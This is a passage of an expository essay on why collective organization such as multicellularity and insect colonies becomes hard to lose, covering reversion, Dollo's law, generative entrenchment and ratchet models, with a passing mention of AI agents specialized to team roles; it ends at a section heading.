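# Generative Entrenchment and Ratchets: Why Collective Organization Becomes Hard to Lose

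## What it means for a collective to be hard to lose

A collective is a group of units, such as cells or insects, whose members live or work as parts of a larger whole. Animal bodies and ant colonies are collectives, and so is the complex cell, which contains the descendants of bacteria that once lived freely. Many collectives seem to have begun as loose groups whose members could leave and live alone, but their members no longer can. Reversion is a lineage's return from collective to solitary life, and a unit that has returned is called a revertant. Evolutionary biologists have proposed several reasons why reversion becomes rare: later traits come to depend on the group, traits that help members inside the group put them at a disadvantage outside it, members divide the work among themselves, and unused abilities decay. A related question is whether AI agents that developers have fitted to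 one role in a team can still finish a task alone.

Simple groups of cells evolve so easily that they should be easy to lose as well, and the biological work starts from this puzzle. Multicellular life has evolved independently at least 25 times, according to *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (Libby, Conlin and colleagues, 2016), and experimenters can produce it anew in the laboratory. In baker's yeast, a single mutation that disables the gene *ACE2* keeps daughter cells attached to their mothers after division, forming clusters known as snowflake yeast. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* (William Ratcliff and colleagues) reports that such clusters evolve in as little as seven days.

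The experimenters favor clusters through settling selection, in which they let a culture stand and carry over the cells that sink fastest. In the experiment behind *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity*, all six populations of another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, contained clusters after seven days of settling selection. Baker's yeast needed 19 days in the same experiment, and never formed clusters without settling selection. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* changes just as readily. Mutations at a few places in its genome alter how much glue it secretes, and can turn a smooth, solitary type into a "wrinkly spreader" that builds a mat where the liquid meets the air. Mutations can also turn the mat-former back into the solitary type.

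Selection would often favor a return to single-celled life, because living in a group can lower fitness, meaning expected success in surviving and reproducing in a stated environment. According to figures collected by Libby and colleagues, snowflake yeast has about 10% lower fitness once settling selection stops, probably because nutrients diffuse poorly into a cluster and its cells grow more slowly. The wrinkly spreader is about 20% less fit than its smooth ancestor in conditions that do not require it to colonize the air–liquid interface. Outside the laboratory, the green alga *Desmodesmus subspicatus* forms colonies when it senses chemicals from the water flea that eats it, but the single-celled form displaces the colonial one where there are no water fleas.

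Selection acts quickly on costs of that size. Suppose the percentages measure offspring lost per generation, and one revertant appears among 100,000 group-living cells after group living has stopped being beneficial. If chance does not eliminate it early, its descendants make up half the population after roughly 110 generations at a 10% cost, or about 50 at a 20% cost, which for microbes is a few weeks at most.

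A collective that evolves easily may not be easy to lose. Many mutations can break a gene but few can repair it, so snowflake yeast may return to single-celled life less easily than they left it. The *Pseudomonas* mats are a clearer example of a collective that is easy to both gain and lose, since they frequently produce solitary revertants. Still, some collectives have lasted through an enormous number of changes in their surroundings. Red algae became multicellular about 1.2 billion years ago and insects began to form colonies about 150 million years ago, and both multicellular red algae and insect colonies still exist.

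### Major transitions and mutual dependence

A major transition in individuality is an evolutionary change in which organisms that once lived and reproduced separately become parts of a new, larger organism. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry framed the modern study of these transitions in a 1995 book. The philosopher Ellen Clarke, in *Origins of evolutionary transitions* (2014), credits them with finding a pattern common to these otherwise diverse transitions. Units that could replicate independently before the transition, they wrote, "can replicate only as part of a larger whole after it". Replicating molecules became parts of cells, cells became parts of animals and plants, and insects became members of colonies. In some transitions the units are close relatives, as the cells of a body are. In others they come from different species, as when one microbe began living inside another and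 the two became the complex cell. This matters for dependence because partners from different species can bring different abilities, whereas relatives start out alike and have to specialize after they join.

The 1995 book also counted changes in how organisms store and transmit information, such as the genetic code and human language. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry 2015) defends keeping both criteria. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in an essay also titled *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, would count only the formation of larger units from formerly free-living ones. The narrower definition is the useful one for studying reversion because it specifies a free-living state to which a lineage could return.

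Maynard Smith and Szathmáry used the term "contingent irreversibility" for a unit's loss of independent replication through accidents of its history inside a larger whole. *The Strange Career of Formerly Independent Things* (2026), a blog post that summarizes their argument, gives the example of worker bees, which cannot leave and found a society of their own. The irreversibility is contingent because members lost their solitary abilities for various reasons unrelated to keeping the group together, and the loss then kept them in it. Contingent irreversibility can therefore help explain why a collective lasts, but not why it formed. Natural selection works on present advantage, so a benefit that arrives millions of generations later cannot have caused the collective to form.

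West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, treat contingent irreversibility and mutual dependence as the same condition, and they test for it by asking whether breaking up the group would prevent its members from replicating. A queen of the higher termites fails to reproduce without her workers, so she and they are mutually dependent. Cells of the slime mold *Dictyostelium* gather into a fruiting body under harsh conditions, but they can live singly for many generations, so they are not mutually dependent. The test applies only to dependence among the members of a particular group. A male lion needs a lioness, zebras to eat and grass to feed the zebras, but none of that affects whether the cells of his body depend on one another.

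Evolution can undo even mutual dependence. West and colleagues mention parasites of humans that have lost their mitochondria, the energy-supplying descendants of free-living bacteria, and several lineages that have lost their plastids, the compartments in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis. In these cases, only the host became able to live without its partner, and no mitochondrion or plastid returned to living freely. In 2015, West and colleagues found almost no research on why members lose particular abilities in the first place.

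### Three questions about reversion

The word "irreversible" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

1. How often do revertants arise?
2. How well do revertants do against members of the group?
3. How much change would restore a lost ability?

A biologist can estimate the rate at which revertants arise by counting solitary types among the offspring of group members. Competition experiments can measure how well revertants do, but the results hold only for the environment tested. For example, a wrinkly spreader outcompetes a smooth revertant at the air–liquid interface but loses to it elsewhere. A revertant's success also depends on rivals outside the group. Clarke points out that the solitary ancestors in every major transition also left solitary descendants, so a revertant may have to compete with lineages that never stopped living alone and have kept getting better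 at it.

The amount of change needed to restore an ability is different from the rate at which revertants arise. The two are related, because a lineage that needs ten mutations to live alone will produce successful solitary offspring less often than a lineage that needs one. But the rate can fall for other reasons, and the amount of change still matters when the rate is zero. For a geneticist who can edit the genome instead of waiting for mutations, the difficulty of the repair depends only on how many edits it would take and whether anyone knows which ones.

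Cancer shows how widely the answers can differ. Cells escape the body's control fairly often, but they don't become successful single-celled organisms, and a great deal would have to change before they could. In the *Pseudomonas* mats, revertants are also frequent, but they flourish away from the interface after very little genetic change. Libby and colleagues build their theory on the first two questions. They describe ratchets, processes whose steps make reversion more harmful to the cell or less likely, and they model these two effects separately. All three questions apply to every case below, from yeast to AI agents, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

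Conditions outside a group can also hold it together before anything inside it does. The biologist Paul Rainey and colleagues call this ecological scaffolding. *Scaffolds and Scaffolding* (Neto, Meynell and Jones, 2023) describes a simulation in which cells live on separate patches with limited food. The fullest patches are the most likely to seed new ones, so restrained, slow-growing cells win while these conditions last. Removing the scaffold tests entrenchment, meaning how much else has come to depend on the group. If the group persists after revertants have had time to appear, something in its members must be holding it together.

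### Leaving a group and cheating inside it

Most research on the stability of major transitions has concerned cheats, which stay in the group and take its benefits without bearing their share of the costs, rather than revertants, which leave. Clarke describes the problem as a game in which solitary units first compete with groups. Once groups have spread, cheats can enter as a third player, so a group may have to withstand competition from both solitary units and cheats.

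The known ways of preventing cheating within a group do little to stop a lineage from leaving group life. Honeybee workers destroy the eggs that other workers lay. An animal develops from a single fertilized egg, so its cells are almost identical genetically and have little to gain by exploiting one another. Neither arrangement prevents a lineage from going solitary when selection favors solitary life. In snowflake yeast, for example, each new cluster passes through a single-cell stage, so its members usually belong to one clone and cheats have almost no opportunity to spread. Ratcliff and colleagues explain that this follows from the geometry of the cluster and requires no special adaptation against cheats. Yet the clusters still have a 10% disadvantage when settling selection stops, and a cell that reverted to solitary life would still benefit.

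West and colleagues count a group as a new individual only if its members depend on one another and have negligible conflict. Some species meet one condition but not the other. Social aphids have little conflict, but the breeders can reproduce without their soldiers. *Melipona* bees cannot live outside the colony, yet between 5% and 14% of individuals compete to become queens, which is wasteful for the colony. In both cases, the level of internal conflict is a misleading guide to how permanent the collective is.

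In practice, reversion and cheating can be hard to tell apart. After ten populations of *K. lactis* had evolved clusters, every population also contained single cells resembling the ancestor. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* classes these cells as free-riders. If such a cell descends from a cluster, it is a revertant that also cheats its neighbors. Measures against cheating can also make individuals more dependent on the group. West and colleagues note that policing influences whether worker bees, wasps and ants develop ovaries at all, so a defense against selfish workers may eventually deprive them of an ability they would need on their own.

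### Dollo's law

In 1893, long before anyone wrote of major transitions, the Belgian paleontologist Louis Dollo proposed that an organism never returns exactly to an earlier state, even in the conditions its ancestors lived in, because it keeps some trace of the stages in between. Later readers often took Dollo's law as the stronger claim that a lost structure cannot reappear. *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution* (Jackman, Lynch and Gibert, 2025) explains this modern version by the mutations that accumulate in the genes an organism would need to rebuild the structure.

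Both versions rest on probability. To recover a complex trait in its ancestral form, a lineage would have to retrace the many steps by which the trait first evolved. *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits* presents this as highly improbable, and adds that reversibility in general depends on how much time has passed and how large the change was. *Neoteny and Evolutionary Strategy*, a recent discussion of salamanders that keep their larval form into adulthood, describes the law as "a probabilistic generalisation rather than a mechanistic constraint". That seems right, so exceptions should turn up occasionally, most often where the loss is recent or small.

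Lost structures do seem to reappear. Some slipper snails may have regained coiled shells after their ancestors lost the coil. Jackman and colleagues report lost structures that have reappeared in natural populations and after spontaneous mutations, and others that researchers have brought back with genetic engineering or drugs. Some of these animals are fully viable, while others never reach adulthood. In a review announced in Elmer Lab's *Dollo's law and evolutionary reversals* (2024), the biologists Kathryn Elmer and Jean Clobert think it very likely that some of the recent cases are real.

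It is harder to say how many of the reported reversals are real. For much of the evidence, biologists mark which living species on a family tree have a trait and infer which ancestors had it. Goldberg and Igić (2008), in *On Phylogenetic Tests of Irreversible Evolution*, found "devastating flaws" in the methods underlying all such studies, but did not conclude that the reported reversals were false. They argued that better models reduce the number of false reversals, and that a convincing test needs evidence beyond the tree and the traits of living species. The word "complex" also weakens Dollo's law, because a defender can always reply that whatever came back was too simple to count.

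For collectives, Dollo's law bears mainly on how much change would restore a lost ability, and even there it rules out only an exact return to the earlier state. A cell or an insect might resume solitary life in a new way, using abilities its solitary ancestors never had, without violating the law. How much change this would take depends on what the lineage has evolved that relies on group life.

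## Generative entrenchment: how dependence on a part protects it from change

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt uses the term "generative entrenchment" for how much of a system depends on a given part. He argues that heavily entrenched parts evolve slowly because changing them disrupts so much else. If group formation is one of these parts, it becomes harder to lose with each new trait that depends on it.

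In *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, Wimsatt and Schank (2004) draw an organism as a directed graph, in which each node stands for a part, a process or an event, and an arrow from A to B means that A affects B. A node's entrenchment is the number of nodes one can reach from it by following the arrows, in any number of steps. In one of their networks of 20 genes, a path runs from gene 16 through genes 13, 19, 14, 17 and 5 to gene 3, and other paths branch off along the way. Gene 16 therefore has an entrenchment of at least six. No arrows leave gene 3, so its entrenchment is zero.

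Wimsatt and Schank deliberately left the measure loose. A plain count treats all dependents as equally important, but a researcher who knew their relative importance could weight them. Wimsatt and Schank include only effects regular enough for selection to act on. They also allow nodes outside the organism, such as the change of seasons, if development relies on them. This is useful for collectives because the rest of the group is part of each ant's or cell's surroundings. In *Articulating Babel* (2019), Wimsatt also treats learned skills as nodes, which depend on each other because some must be mastered before others.

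Wimsatt and Schank credit the zoologist Rupert Riedl with the first detailed argument of this kind. Riedl used the term "burden" and drew most of his examples from anatomy. He traced, for example, how features of the mammalian limb became fixed in layers over evolutionary time. The biologist Wallace Arthur developed a similar account from 1982 onward, starting from how cells divide and branch into lineages as an embryo grows. In *Entrenchment as a Theoretical Tool in Evolutionary Developmental Biology*, Wimsatt (2015) recalls his astonishment that Arthur was speaking on the same topic on the same day at a 1985 conference. Riedl's book had much less influence than Wimsatt thinks it deserved, partly because the 1977 paper that presented the theory to English-speaking biologists contained no biological examples.

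### Why heavily used parts rarely change

Wimsatt first worked out the idea with a combination lock, which he adapted from the economist Herbert Simon. The lock has ten wheels with ten positions each. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right position, a thief needs about 50 tries to open the lock. Without the clicks, the thief needs about five billion. In Wimsatt's "developmental lock", the wheels click, but turning any wheel resets the correct positions of all the wheels to its right at random. Someone who has solved the lock can change the last wheel without disturbing any other. If they change the first wheel, there is only a one in a billion chance that the other nine are all still correct.

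Organisms tolerate change better than that. Suppose that when an upstream part changes, each of its *n* dependents independently has a 0.9 probability of still working. The probability that all of them still work is 0.9^*n*, which is 0.59 for five dependents, 0.12 for 20 and 0.005 for 50. With 50 dependents, only about one change in 200 leaves everything working, and most of those changes would not improve anything. Wimsatt and Schank describe the same pattern in the simplest models of selection, where the chance that a change is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of downstream nodes.

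The multiplication assumes that each dependent survives or fails independently of the others. Real traits often share a mechanism, so they tend to survive or fail together, which raises the chance that all of them survive. If all 50 always survived or failed together, that chance would be 0.9. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, and at 0.99 per dependent, all 50 survive with probability 0.61. The calculation also counts a change as a failure if even one dependent breaks, although an organism might manage without it. The exact numbers are therefore unreliable. It is safer to conclude that adding a dependent lowers the odds, since this holds whenever the new dependent could fail while the others survive.

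Mutations still affect entrenched traits, but selection removes the resulting variants. Nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, yet the seventh often varies in human embryos and can grow a projection like a rib. The biologist Frietson Galis found that these embryos usually have severe abnormalities elsewhere, and that the variation is associated with stillbirth and with cancers that arise in the embryo. Birds vary much more in their number of neck vertebrae, with as many as 25 in swans, and Galis correctly predicted that birds would have low cancer rates.

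By the same logic, the entrenchment of group formation would make revertants do worse and need more repair, but it would not make them arise less often. That puts it closer to what Libby and colleagues call a type 1 ratchet, which lowers the fitness of revertants, than to a type 2 ratchet, which makes reversion rare.

### Simulated gene networks

In 1985 the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman used a simulation to argue that selection cannot preserve a complicated gene network. His population had 100 circuits, each with 20 genes and 20 connections through which genes influenced one another. In each generation, each end of a connection had a 0.005 probability of mutating, which reattached that end to a random gene. Every connection that differed from an ideal wiring diagram reduced a circuit's fitness by 5% of its original value. After 1,000 generations of selection, the circuits had lost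 about 45% of their good connections. Kauffman concluded that most of the order in large gene networks must be order that random networks also have.

Kauffman had given every connection the same value, although in almost any network some connections lead to many genes and others to none. Jeffrey Schank, then Wimsatt's graduate student, repeated the simulation with a larger penalty for losing connections that had more genes downstream (Schank and Wimsatt 1987). The circuits lost about half of their good connections, much as Kauffman's had, but almost all of the lost connections had few genes downstream. Connections with many genes downstream survived even when selection on them was not much stronger than on those that disappeared.

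Schank and Wimsatt assumed that parts with more dependents matter more to an organism and set the penalties in their simulation accordingly, so their result is not evidence for that assumption. It shows that, if the assumption holds, selection too weak to preserve a whole network can still preserve the parts on which most of it relies.

A larger version had 100 genes and 100 connections, with the connections divided equally into five classes. Losing a connection reduced a circuit's fitness by 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% or 6% of its original value, depending on the class. Kauffman's penalties had added up to 100%, so a circuit reached zero fitness only when it had lost every connection. In the new version the penalties added up to 400%, and a circuit left no offspring once its losses reached 100%. This is more realistic, since an animal dies long before all of its genes have failed. The circuits kept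 about 70% of their good connections. Connections in the 2% and 3% classes became less common throughout the run. Those in the 5% and 6% classes declined briefly, then recovered until almost every circuit had them, while the 4% class stayed between 76% and 80%.

The recovery happens because small losses make large ones proportionally more damaging. Losing a connection that contributes 0.05 to fitness lowers a circuit's fitness by 5% if the circuit is at full fitness, but by 10% if other losses have already reduced it to 0.5. Selection on the major connections therefore grew stronger as minor ones disappeared. The population's average fitness ended at around a tenth of its starting value, so the population could sustain itself only if its members could produce ten or more offspring each.

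A connection's rank mattered more than its absolute value. In networks with the same total penalties, a connection worth 2.5% of the original fitness had a frequency of 93% when it was in the most valuable class and 25% when it was in the least valuable. If this carries over to collectives, judging how secure group formation is would require knowing both how many traits rely on it and how much relies on the lineage's other traits.

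In one run with only ten circuits, chance eliminated two of the eight most valuable connections within 100 generations. Mutation restored one after generation 400 and the other after generation 1300. Wimsatt and Schank think losses of this size require a small population and easy conditions, such as those early in the run, when the circuits still had more fitness than they needed. If so, an entrenched collective is most likely to lose group living in a small population with plenty of food and few competitors.

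### Group formation as an entrenched part

Wimsatt and Schank apply their graph to one collective, the army ant colony. Several species alternate between settled and nomadic phases in a cycle that lasts more than a month. Developing larvae and newly emerged workers stimulate the adult workers chemically and by touch, which helps to start the nomadic phase. In the graph, the rules by which individual ants respond to one another are upstream of the whole colony's behavior, so a mutation that changed how workers react to larvae could disrupt the entire colony's movements. Wimsatt and Schank infer that the rules become entrenched.

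Wimsatt and Schank's example concerns rules inside a colony that already exists. The same reasoning can be extended to whatever makes a group form, although they do not take that step. A lineage might begin, like snowflake yeast, with a single mutation that makes cells cluster. At first, only the speed at which clusters sink depends on the cells staying attached, so attachment has an entrenchment of one. Later mutations add three traits that also depend on attachment: a cell shape that makes clusters harder to break, inner cells that stop dividing when crowded, and outer cells that pass food inward. Attachment now has an entrenchment of four, although the original mutation has not changed.

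Entrenchment of this kind may reinforce itself. Later traits can safely depend on a feature that is always present, and each trait that does so strengthens selection against losing it. Wimsatt argues that even if all parts of a system started out equally entrenched, mutations and environmental changes would create small differences, and selection would tend to widen them. Group living that has lasted a long time should therefore have more traits that depend on it, and be harder to lose, than group living that began recently.

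An animal needs nearly everything that its early development leads to, so a failure downstream is almost always harmful. A cell that leaves a cluster, however, does not need all the traits that relied on the cluster. For example, it has no use for a shape that keeps clusters from breaking, and if that shape is harmless in a single cell, the cell loses nothing when the shape no longer serves its function. But the cell still has to eat, so leaving could be fatal if it has come to rely on its neighbors for food.

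Counting the traits that depend on a group can therefore overstate how hard the group is to leave. While group life is beneficial, every trait that makes it more so adds to what a revertant gives up. Once conditions favor solitary life, those benefits no longer hold the group together. The difficulty of leaving then depends on whether members have come to meet their basic needs through the group, and whether traits that evolved for group life do harm outside it. A cluster with 20 traits that are useful only within the cluster could be easier to leave than one with a single arrangement for sharing food.

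### The hourglass objection

Events early in development usually have more consequences than later ones, so the theory seems to predict that early stages evolve most slowly. This would explain a pattern that the nineteenth-century embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer described, in which the embryos of related animals start out alike and gradually diverge. Wimsatt and Schank expected variation between species to widen through development like a cone.

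The earliest stages often vary more than that. In many animal groups, embryos begin quite differently, come to resemble one another partway through development, and then diverge again. Biologists call this pattern the developmental hourglass, and its narrow part is the phylotypic stage, a term Klaus Sander introduced in 1983. Early development has diverged considerably in some species of amphibians and sea squirts. Some echinoderms, the group that includes sea urchins, have dropped their larval stage with little apparent harm. Entrenchment should have prevented this kind of change, since larvae come well before adults.

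Wimsatt and Schank point out that their critics accept entrenchment as an explanation for everything after the narrow stage. Wimsatt and Schank suspect that the steps before it are heavily entrenched within each lineage, since disturbing them in experiments causes serious problems. They also suspect that related lineages have evolved different routes to the same intermediate stage. This could happen through canalization, in which development corrects for disturbances so that different starting points lead to the same result. Later structures would then depend on the result and not on how the embryo reached it. Arthur instead responded to the same evidence by limiting the cases to which von Baer's pattern applies.

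The reply counts against a crude version of the theory, in which earlier steps are always more entrenched. How early a step comes is only a rough guide to how much depends on it, and Wimsatt and Schank's own diagrams include early changes with few effects. But the reply also makes the theory too easy to defend, because whenever an early stage turns out to vary, a defender can say that little must have depended on its details. That answer supports the theory only if there is evidence for it other than the variation itself.

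If lineages can reach the same stage by different routes, a collective might change how it forms without ceasing to be one. Suppose a lineage of snowflake yeast evolved a glue that held its cells together. It could then lose the original mutation in *ACE2* without disrupting any trait that needed the cells to stay together. Wimsatt and Schank describe a similar replacement in insects, where the gene *bicoid* took control of existing circuits early in development while preserving their later effects. The older control links became redundant and eventually disappeared, which made the change irreversible. A collective that replaced its original way of forming could likewise lose the ability to separate into independent members through a simple mutation.

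### Duplication, redundancy and modularity

Several common features of organisms reduce entrenchment, so it does not always grow with complexity. After a gene is duplicated, one copy can change while the other keeps performing the original function. Redundancy has the same effect when two different parts can perform one function. A modular organism has few connections between its major parts, so a change in one part rarely spreads to the others. Wimsatt and Schank leave all three features out of their models, and concede that this may explain some of the exceptions to their predictions.

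The earlier arithmetic illustrates how much these features can matter. If 50 traits rely on a part, and each survives a change to it with probability 0.9, the chance that all 50 survive is about 0.005. If each trait also has an independent backup that works with probability 0.9, its function is lost only when both versions fail, which happens one time in 100, and the chance that all 50 functions survive rises to 0.61. Modularity has a similar effect. If a change can reach only five of the 50 traits, the chance is 0.59 even without backups.

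In a collective, the most important backup is a member's solitary capacity, meaning an ability it needs to survive, reproduce or finish a task alone. A cell that receives food from its neighbors but can still feed itself may feed more efficiently inside the cluster, but it would not starve if it left. The entrenchment of group formation therefore depends on which solitary abilities members have kept as well as on what the group has added, and it can increase without any new trait when an old ability decays.

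Wimsatt and Schank also found a limit to how independent any two parts can be. In their simulations, organisms close to the threshold of survival could lose almost nothing and still survive, not even a part with no developmental link to the rest. They call this the "last straw" principle. A healthy, well-fed cell might survive losing several group benefits, when the same loss would kill a cell already weakened by other mutations. An experiment that separates members under comfortable laboratory conditions could therefore underestimate how much they rely on the group.

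### Measuring entrenchment without assuming it

Wimsatt and Schank report that developmental geneticists commonly infer that a gene is important if it has changed little, and that it will change little if it is important. Both inferences are reasonable rules of thumb, but using the first to test the second would be circular, since a gene would count as entrenched only because it had been conserved. Testing the theory therefore requires a measure of dependence that does not use evolutionary history.

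The most direct way to measure dependence on a part is to disturb it and see what fails. In 1987 Nicolas Rasmussen used the effects of 22 developmental mutants to map which steps in the fruit fly's development rely on which others, and Wimsatt considers the map basically correct today. Galis and the theoretical biologist Hans Metz similarly surveyed medical and experimental records of abnormal mammalian development, and found that disturbances during the phylotypic stage caused higher mortality. The resulting abnormalities were also diverse, which suggests that they arose from many interacting parts rather than one vital process. These findings support the reply to the hourglass objection much better than the similarity of the embryos does, because they show that the stage that varies least between species is also the one where disturbance does the most damage.

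Proteins provide another independent check. In 1972 Richard Dickerson compared cytochrome c, a protein that carries electrons, across 38 organisms. Some positions in the protein never varied, while others could hold as many as nine different amino acids. X-ray images of the molecule showed that the conserved positions included those that held its iron-containing group in place. A later analysis of 7,180 fruit fly genes found a widespread association between conservation and pleiotropy, the influence of one gene on several traits. This is good evidence for a general tendency, but it doesn't allow biologists to predict how long any particular gene will last.

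With all of these methods, researchers still choose how to draw the graph. Dividing one organ into ten nodes gives everything upstream of it nine more dependents, without any change in the organism. The result also depends on the level of description. Flies and vertebrates share a network of roles that begins the formation of the heart, but the genes that fill those roles can differ. Researchers who compare gene sequences will therefore see change where those who compare roles see conservation. For a fair test, they have to decide what counts as a part before looking at what has been conserved.

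For collectives, the corresponding measurement is a solo test, which records what a member can do when separated from its group. An experimenter could isolate cells or insects, list the needs they no longer meet, and compare the results with how often related lineages have returned to solitary life. Lineages whose members leave more needs unmet when alone should have produced fewer successful returns. The solo test requires no knowledge of a lineage's history, so the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

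## Two kinds of ratchet: costly reversion and rare reversion

A solo test can show what a cell would lose by leaving its group, but not how long group living would last once conditions favored solitary life. Libby and Ratcliff addressed that problem in *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), proposing that cells in groups acquire traits that entrench them in group life, which keeps the group stable while it becomes more complex. In 2016, they worked with Peter Conlin and Ben Kerr to develop the idea into a mathematical model of type 1 ratchets, which make cells that revert to solitary life less fit, and type 2 ratchets, which make such cells rarer.

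### How the model works

Libby and colleagues simulate a population of I cells, which live independently, and G cells, which live in groups. One environment favors I cells and the other favors G cells. A cell starts with a fitness of 1 in the environment that suits it and 1 − *c* in the other, so *c* is the fitness a cell initially loses by being the wrong type for its environment.

Each round starts with 100 cells. The computer repeatedly chooses a cell to divide, with a probability proportional to the cell's fitness, until there are 100,000. It then keeps 100 cells at random to start the next round. A round therefore takes about ten doublings.

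One cell division in 1,000 produces a beneficial mutation. That makes about 100 mutations per round, most of which are lost in the bottleneck at the end. The benefit, *s*, is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1/35 (about 0.029), so small benefits are common and large ones are rare. A dividing cell can also switch between types G and I, and in the basic model a switch is equally likely in either direction. An I cell that descends from G cells is called a revertant.

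### Type 1: making reversion costly

In the model, a mutation of size *s* raises a G cell's fitness by *s* in the group-favoring environment and by a fifth as much in the other environment. Without ratcheting, the mutation has no effect on a descendant that reverts. With ratcheting, the mutation is pleiotropic and also lowers the fitness of any revertant that inherits it by *s* in both environments.

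| Cell, after one mutation of size *s* | Fitness where groups are favored | Fitness where solitary life is favored |
|---|---|---|
| G cell | 1 + *s* | 1 − *c* + 0.2*s* |
| Revertant, without ratcheting | 1 − *c* | 1 |
| Revertant, with ratcheting | 1 − *c* − *s* | 1 − *s* |

The values in the right-hand column determine whether groups survive a change in conditions. A revertant's advantage there is its fitness minus that of a G cell. This advantage is *c* before any mutations, and one mutation reduces it to *c* − 0.2*s* without ratcheting or *c* − 1.2*s* with it. If *c* is 0.1 and every mutation is of average size, it takes three mutations to erase the advantage with ratcheting and eighteen without. These counts are probably too high, since larger mutations are more likely to spread.

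Even one or two ratcheting mutations considerably delay a takeover by revertants. The time a takeover needs is roughly inversely proportional to the revertants' advantage. When *c* is 0.1, one average mutation makes the takeover about one and a half times as long, and two make it about three times as long.

In the simulations, Libby and colleagues kept populations in the group-favoring environment for various periods and then moved them to the solitary-favoring one. They recorded how many rounds passed before I cells made up 99% of the population, and took the median of 100 runs. Without ratcheting, a longer stay in the group-favoring environment delayed this takeover only slightly, by giving G cells time to eliminate existing I cells. Ratcheting made this delay much longer. In some populations, the takeover took three to five times the median, depending on how many ratcheting mutations had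 spread and how large they were. When mutations had made revertants less fit than G cells, some populations still contained G cells when the simulation stopped after 300 rounds, or about 3,000 generations.

When Libby and colleagues raised *c* from 0.1 to 0.5, the effect disappeared, and populations with and without ratcheting behaved alike over the periods examined. This is partly because erasing an advantage of 0.5 takes fifteen average mutations even with ratcheting. This type 1 ratchet therefore protects groups only when group life is not much worse than solitary life in bad times. Larger populations or wider bottlenecks would strengthen the ratchet, since more mutations would arise and survive.

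A lineage becomes locked into group life only some way past the point where a revertant's advantage reaches zero. After three average ratcheting mutations, a revertant in the solitary-favoring environment has a fitness of 0.914 and a G cell has 0.917. One average mutation suited to solitary life would add 0.029 to the revertant's fitness and put it back ahead, while a G cell's average mutation adds only 0.006 in that environment. After six ratcheting mutations, the revertant is about 0.11 behind and would need roughly four such improvements, which it is unlikely to accumulate before G cells displace it.

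The harm also falls only on revertants whose ancestors carried the mutation. I cells whose ancestors never joined a group are unaffected, so if any remain when conditions change, they could displace even a thoroughly ratcheted lineage.

The model applies equally to group and solitary life. A mutation that adapts an I cell to living alone harms its group-living descendants by the same rule, so long periods in the solitary-favoring environment would entrench solitary life. Whether a lineage becomes entrenched in group or solitary life depends on which conditions last longer and which type is common when they begin.

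### Type 2: making reversion rare

In a steady group-favoring environment, a G cell that produces I cells is wasting offspring. Libby and colleagues show this with a simpler model, which counts cells in steps and leaves out switching back from I to G. In each step, every G cell survives and produces one offspring, which is an I cell with probability *p*. Every I cell survives and produces 1 − *c* offspring on average. If *G* and *I* are the numbers of cells now, the numbers after one step are:

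*G′* = (2 − *p*)*G*

*I′* = (2 − *c*)*I* + *pG*

In the extreme case where *c* is 2, each I cell disappears after one step, so one G cell leaves 2(2 − *p*)^(*t* − 1) cells after *t* steps. After ten steps, there are about 645 cells if *p* is 0.1, 1,019 if *p* is 0.001 and 1,024 if *p* is zero. If *c* is 0.1, the corresponding totals are about 936, 1,023 and 1,024. Lowering the switching probability increases the total in both cases, but by much less when I cells do almost as well as G cells.

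Libby and colleagues then let the switching probability mutate in the full simulation. In populations that stayed in the group-favoring environment, it fell from 0.1 to about 0.001 within 200 rounds, whether *c* was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9. It stopped there because a further drop would have brought almost no advantage. Even in the extreme case above, going from 0.001 to zero adds less than half a percent to a lineage's growth in a round. Chance generally outweighs selection when an advantage is smaller than one divided by the number of survivors, and the bottleneck leaves only 100 cells, so the threshold here is 1%. Mutation also kept changing the switching probability, at a rate of 0.001.

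A hundredfold fall in the reversion rate gives less protection than one might expect. A population that goes through 100,000 divisions per round still produces about 100 revertants each round. If revertants have a 10% advantage, starting at one cell in 1,000 instead of one in ten gives them only about 45 more generations to go before they make up half the population. Halving their advantage would delay them more. For revertants that start at one in 1,000, it would double the time to reach half the population, from about 65 generations to about 135.

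Rarity protects a group much better when revertants are so scarce that none appear while conditions favor them. At one reversion per million divisions, the same population would produce a revertant about once in ten rounds. Libby and colleagues suggest two ways a lineage might reach such a low rate, though they simulate neither. It could lose a gene essential for solitary life, or its genes could change so that reversion takes several mutations instead of one. Their evolved switching rate shows that selection can favor rarer reversion, but the near-total loss of reversion in animals and plants requires one of these stronger mechanisms or a type 1 ratchet.

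### How each ratchet helps the other

A type 1 ratchet works best when *c* is small, because a few mutations can close the gap. But when the gap is small, selection to reduce switching is weak, so a type 2 ratchet evolves most readily when *c* is large. Libby and colleagues therefore expect one type to dominate in any single environment.

They can still reinforce each other when the environment changes back and forth. If ten generations that favor groups alternate with ten that favor solitary life, and the wrong type always carries a penalty of 0.1, the best switching probability is about 0.2. A lineage that always produces some of each type already has members suited to the next environment. Selection would therefore maintain frequent reversion, which is the opposite of a type 2 ratchet.

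Suppose a type 1 mutation reduces the revertants' advantage in the solitary-favoring period from 0.1 to 0.07. A mutation of size 0.025, slightly smaller than average, would be enough to do this. G cells then lose less in the solitary-favoring period than I cells lose in the group-favoring period, so a lineage does best by remaining G cells throughout, and the best switching probability falls below one in a million. A small change can have this effect because switching gave little benefit even before the mutation. By the model's equations, a lineage that switched at 0.2 ended each cycle with only about 1.4% more cells than one that never switched.

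Help in the other direction is weaker. When fewer offspring switch, more G cells are dividing, so one of them is more likely to get a mutation large enough to close the gap in one step. Libby and colleagues calculate that reduced switching can raise the odds 2.4-fold for a gap of 0.5 and threefold for a gap of 0.75, but they measure this against a worst case in which every offspring switches. If *c* is 0.1 and a round begins with only G cells, they make up about 66% of the population after ten steps at a switching probability of 0.1, and 99.6% at 0.001. Lowering the probability from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore improves the odds by about half at most.

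### Which life cycles let ratcheting mutations spread

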